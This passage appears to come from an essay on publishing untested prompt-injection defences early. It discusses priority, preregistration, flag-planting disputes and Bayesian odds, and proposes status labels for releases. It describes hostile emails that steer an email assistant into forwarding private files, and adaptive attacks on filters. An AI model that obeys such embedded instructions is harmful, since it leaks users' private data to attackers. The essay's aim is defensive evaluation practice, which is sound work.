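A public date lets an author without a famous employer prove that they had an idea by a certain day. It can also pressure others to publish quickly. Arora (2013), in *Thoughts on Paper Publishing in the Digital Age*, describes a rule that his younger colleagues in theoretical computer science already took for granted: once a result appears on arXiv, others have a few days to post their own version, after which they can't claim to have found it independently. Arora expects such rules to encourage authors to post hasty papers, and sketches meant to claim credit later. LeCun replies that a date alone doesn't bring credit, because later authors decide whom to cite. They often choose the paper that first demonstrated a method convincingly over the one that first proposed it.

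If LeCun is right, early publication does less harm but also benefits the author less. He has several times seen a researcher from a small country publish an idea in an obscure place, a prominent researcher reinvent it years later, and everyone cite the prominent one. The first researcher got nothing for having the earlier public date. LeCun thinks open comments on papers would make this rarer, but someone would still have to find the older paper and care enough to mention it.

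A dated plan is meant to stop authors from running several tests and publishing only the flattering ones. However, the date doesn't show whether they had already run the test when they published the plan. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), a dialogue about natural-language processing (NLP), includes an imagined example in which the Greek physician Hippocrates has two hypotheses about wounded soldiers, examines the soldiers, and then registers only the hypothesis that fits. In the same way, an author could run 500 attacks on a filter, see that 5% succeed, and then publish a "prediction" that less than 10% will.

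The answer in the dialogue is to register a study before collecting the data. For a defence, this works if someone else writes the attacks after the plan is public. Søgaard and colleagues cite an experimental economics study in which greater reliance on preregistration improved estimates of effect sizes. This argument supports publishing a test plan, but many early releases contain only a design.

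### The case for waiting

The opposing argument also has four premises.

1. Readers take a DOI and a repository as signs of validation. (Evidence: none that measures it.)
2. Users may deploy the code. (Evidence: none that measures it.)
3. Proposals are cheaper to write than to test. (Evidence: good for the difference in cost, anecdotal for the harm.)
4. Early claims take credit from those who do the work. (Evidence: opinions and individual cases.)

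If these are true, authors should wait until they have results.

A reader could mistake a DOI for a sign of approval, but there seems to be no study of how often this happens. Cho, a deep-learning researcher, wrote in 2016 that preprints without thorough experiments may lead readers to wrong conclusions. An author can address this concern by stating plainly that the defence is untested, although some readers will overlook the statement. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a study of retracted AI papers, many of which were still cited after retraction, in some cases up to eight times as often as before. Some of those citations may have been critical, but if a formal retraction doesn't stop people from relying on a paper, a sentence in the abstract won't always stop them either.

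Supporters of early publication can argue that a filter that stops some attacks is better than none, but this is true only if its users don't take more risks because of it. Suppose a company's assistant reads 100 hostile emails a month and 30 of the attacks succeed. The company installs an untested filter that halves the success rate to 15%. Reassured, it connects the assistant to more mailboxes, and the assistant now reads 300 hostile emails a month. Of these attacks, 45 succeed, which is 15 more than before the company installed the filter. A warning against real use would help if the person installing the code read it.

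Thin proposals take up other people's time. Cho estimates that a reader spends 10 to 30 minutes on a half-finished preprint before deciding to wait for the next version. If 200 people spend 20 minutes each, they lose about 67 hours, probably far more than an author with an AI assistant spent writing it. LeCun expects bad papers to do little damage because people will ignore them and because authors who post in public risk their reputations. But an author with no reputation in the field has little to lose, and LeCun made his proposal by 2013, when Arora responded to it, long before language models could produce a plausible paper in minutes.

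Preprint servers have responded by restricting who may post. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, arXiv now requires first-time authors to find an endorser. The commentator luispedro criticises newer arXiv penalties that make authors go through peer review before posting, arguing that they can punish a junior co-author for something outside their control. Such rules probably reduce the number of bad papers. But they favour authors with contacts and a record, who can still post an untested defence, while a newcomer has to look for an endorser even if their results are good.

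### Goldberg's criticism of flag-planting

Researchers use the terms flag-planting and claim-staking for rushing out a paper to be first. The best-known dispute about it in AI began in June 2017, when Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher at Bar-Ilan University, published a 3,500-word attack on a preprint from MILA, a prominent Montreal laboratory. The preprint, *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, generated text with a method that had worked well for images. Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) describes the exchange.

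Goldberg objected that the title greatly overstated the paper's results. He suggested an alternative title describing a slightly better trick that "Somewhat Works" for short sequences with small vocabularies. He also criticised the evaluation, which partly used sentences from artificial grammars, some of them ungrammatical in English. He worried most that, because the laboratory was famous, everyone who later worked on the subject would have to cite the preprint, however poor it was. He compared such papers to patent trolling, the abuse of an otherwise reasonable system for claiming inventions.

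The next day, LeCun defended arXiv as a much more efficient way to exchange research than traditional publication, and asked for patience while two fields learned each other's methods. Clark (2017), in the newsletter *Import AI*, agreed that Goldberg's points about thin papers were legitimate but sided with arXiv, expecting the community to weed out bad work over time. Bengio, in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, also thinks arXiv now spreads ideas much better than conferences do. François Chollet, then at Google, blamed half-baked papers with misleading claims on poor incentives.

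Reiter (2017), in *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, added that papers on computer-generated text in top reviewed venues also had major problems, though perhaps less drastic ones. This weakens the case for waiting, since SABRE had also passed peer review at a leading conference, but flag-planting can still do harm.

Goldberg's criticism applies only partly to untested defences, because the Montreal paper did contain experiments and much of his complaint was about exaggeration. A title like the one he proposed would have addressed the exaggeration. The episode gives some support to both sides. A detailed public criticism appeared soon after the preprint, as advocates of early publication would hope, but an expert would hardly have written 3,500 words about a preprint from an unknown author.

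Harm to the people who test defences is harder to establish. According to Søgaard and colleagues, supporters of preregistration argue that a corrected study is harder to get past reviewers than the flawed one that came first. Suppose one person posts the idea of a filter that compares an email's stated purpose with its instructions, and another spends a year building and attacking one. A reviewer might reject the second paper as unoriginal, although it contains all the evidence. If LeCun is right about how people cite, the second author will eventually get most of the credit. Neither side has counted how often each outcome occurs. Later authors can reduce the problem by citing the proposal for the idea and the test for the evidence, and reviewers can help by treating a first serious test as a new result.

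### Reviewing the plan before the results exist

Authors can also publish a test plan first and the results later. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In preregistration, authors time-stamp their planned analysis before doing the research, and nobody has to review it. In a registered report, peer reviewers assess the plan and decide whether to accept the paper before the experiments take place. Writers on the subject often call both "preregistration".

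| | Untested preprint | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists before the test | A design, perhaps with code | A dated test plan | A test plan that reviewers have accepted |
| Who assesses the plan | Nobody | Nobody | Peer reviewers |
| What happens if the defence fails | The authors can keep quiet | Readers can notice the missing result if the plan is public | The failure can be published like a success |

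Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue in *Preregistering NLP research* for registered reports as a basis for slower, more careful research. For Søgaard and colleagues, the main attraction of registered reports is that reviewers can't prefer positive results when there are no results to see.

NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021 tried what most fields call registered reports, under the name "pre-registration". *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules of the first workshop. Authors submitted papers without experimental results, describing the protocol they would follow after acceptance. Reviewers judged the argument for the idea and the design of the experiment. The organisers hoped to make researchers less dependent on beating the best published score, and to stop different groups from repeating the same unreported failures.

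One of the 23 papers in the proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020), shows how pre-registration can work for a defence. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Liu, Li and Chen (2020) proposed that three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, would make a model harder to fool with adversarial examples: the width of the network, a process that weakens certain connections, and the sparseness of the wiring in one layer. None of the three produced a significant improvement in the experiments, and the workshop published the paper anyway. Under ordinary rules, the researchers might have left the idea as an attractive untested proposal or dropped it without reporting it. A single paper can't show how often pre-registration has this effect, and the workshop had no comparison group.

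One weakness of the format that matters for defences is that many projects start without a clear hypothesis. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a study of a multilingual model in which nobody could have predicted the most interesting findings. An adaptive attack is exploratory in the same way, because the attacker chooses each attempt after seeing the last. A plan for such a test therefore can't list the attacks, but it can fix the threat model, the number of attempts, the definition of a success and the result that would count as failure, and leave the attacker free within those limits.

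Registration could also make publication bias worse. One speaker in the dialogue suggests that if reviewers keep favouring positive results, researchers will register only hypotheses that are almost sure to succeed. For a defence, that might mean planning to test a filter on last year's attacks. Reviewers of a registered report could object to such a plan, but a time stamp alone would not prevent it.

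Preregistration is especially useful to a lone author because it needs no reviewers, only a third party to date the document. Zenodo already does this, and a DOI for a test plan can show that the author set the standard before an outside attacker produced the result.

### How much each piece of evidence should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should raise confidence in a defence. It compares how often robust and weak defences would produce that evidence:

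odds after the evidence = odds before it × (share of robust defences that have it ÷ share of weak defences that have it)

The numbers in this example are invented. A defence is robust here if an attacker who has read its code succeeds less than 5% of the time within a stated number of attempts. Suppose 10,000 authors each publish one defence with a DOI, and 1,000 of these defences are robust. Suppose also that 95% of the robust defences and 90% of the weak ones pass a static test. An independent team then runs an adaptive test on those that passed, and 90% of the robust ones and 10% of the weak ones pass that too.

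| Evidence | Robust defences | Weak defences | Chance that such a defence is robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| A DOI | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| A DOI and a passed static test | 950 | 8,100 | 10.5% |
| The same, and a passed adaptive test | 855 | 810 | 51.4% |

A DOI doesn't help readers judge whether a defence is robust, because robust and weak defences get one equally often. This would still be true if only half of each group had one. If careful authors were more likely to get a DOI, it would count slightly in a defence's favour, but nobody has shown that they are.

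Passing the static test raises the probability that a defence is robust by half a percentage point, because nearly every weak defence passes too. Passing the adaptive test raises it much more, because a robust defence is nine times as likely to pass as a weak one. Almost half of the defences that pass both tests are still weak, because so many were weak to begin with. Failing the adaptive test is more conclusive than passing it, since only 1.3% of the defences that pass the static test but fail the adaptive one are robust.

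The final figure depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed assumption | Chance after passing both tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 1% of defences are robust at the start | 9% |
| 30% of defences are robust at the start | 80% |
| 50% of weak defences pass the static test | 66% |
| 30% of weak defences pass the adaptive test, because the attackers are less skilled | 26% |
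| 2% of weak defences pass the adaptive test, because the attackers are very skilled | 84% |
| Authors commission three adaptive tests and mention only a pass | 30% |

The last row shows the effect of selective reporting. A weak defence has a 10% chance of passing one adaptive test but about a 27% chance of passing at least one of three, if the tests are independent. A reader who sees only the pass and assumes it was the only test would be far too confident in the defence. A public plan that states the number of tests would prevent this mistake.

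Nobody has measured the real values of these inputs. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke suggest that weak defences often do well on their authors' own tests, but the team didn't choose them at random. The calculation also assumes that a weak defence that passes one test is no more likely than any other weak defence to pass the second. If both tests use similar attacks, the second adds less than the table suggests.

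If these inputs are roughly right, a rule that authors must test before publishing would achieve little. If a static test satisfied the rule, passing it should raise readers' confidence in a defence only from 10% to 10.5%. The test would still be worth running, because it catches the worst failures, such as a detector that labels every email safe. If the rule required an independent adaptive test, most authors could never publish, because outside attackers usually start from public papers and code. It makes more sense to let authors publish untested defences, but require them to describe those defences accurately.

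### Four labels for an early release

An author can do this on a single page, with four labels that both sides have reason to accept. The labels let the author publish without delay and keep priority, and they address the main fear of those who would rather wait, that readers will mistake a proposal for a tested product.

The **stated status** tells readers how far the work has got. For the email filter, it could read: "The design is complete and the code partly works. No attack test has been run. The filter is not for use with real email." The status belongs in the abstract, the README and the Zenodo description, because many readers will see only one of them. The author should also date it and name the version it covers.

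The **list of placeholders** names each unfinished component, the file that contains it, and what the code does now. An entry might read, "`detector.py` is meant to contain a trained classifier. It currently matches ten phrases." Testers can then avoid spending time on components that don't exist yet.

A **table that links each claim to its evidence** prevents a result for one part of the system from lending credibility to the rest.

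| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The filter checks every email before the assistant reads it | Software test in the repository, with the command that runs it | Checked by the author |
| The filter stops instructions to forward private messages | None | Untested |
| The filter blocks fewer than 1% of harmless emails | None | Prediction |
| The filter detects instructions hidden in images | None | Not claimed for this version |

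Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a similar scheme for conference papers, in which reviewers mark the experiment logs as consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable, and rate the recalculated scores in a comparable way. Both ratings default to "unavailable". An early release should likewise treat an empty cell as "untested", never as a pass.

Finally, the author describes **a test that would refute the defence**, which must specify the threat model, the number of attempts and the results that count as failure. For the email filter, the author could write: "The attacker has the code and controls the text of incoming emails. The defence fails if the assistant forwards a marked file in more than 5 of 100 scenarios, with 50 attempts allowed in each, or if the filter blocks more than 5 of 500 harmless emails." The evaluation plan by Fatouros and colleagues is a good model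 for pass criteria.

*Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that people can game any automated policy for directing reviewers' attention. If a repository ranked defences by how complete their labels were, authors would soon have an AI assistant fill in every cell. It is safer to use the labels as a guide to what needs checking. They should also stay short, because a speaker in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues warns that registration forms tend to gain requirements until they obscure the information they were meant to show.

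It is also unknown whether the labels would change what readers do. Researchers could test this at little expense by giving two groups of developers the same preprint, with the labels for only one group, and asking both whether they would install the filter on a company mailbox.
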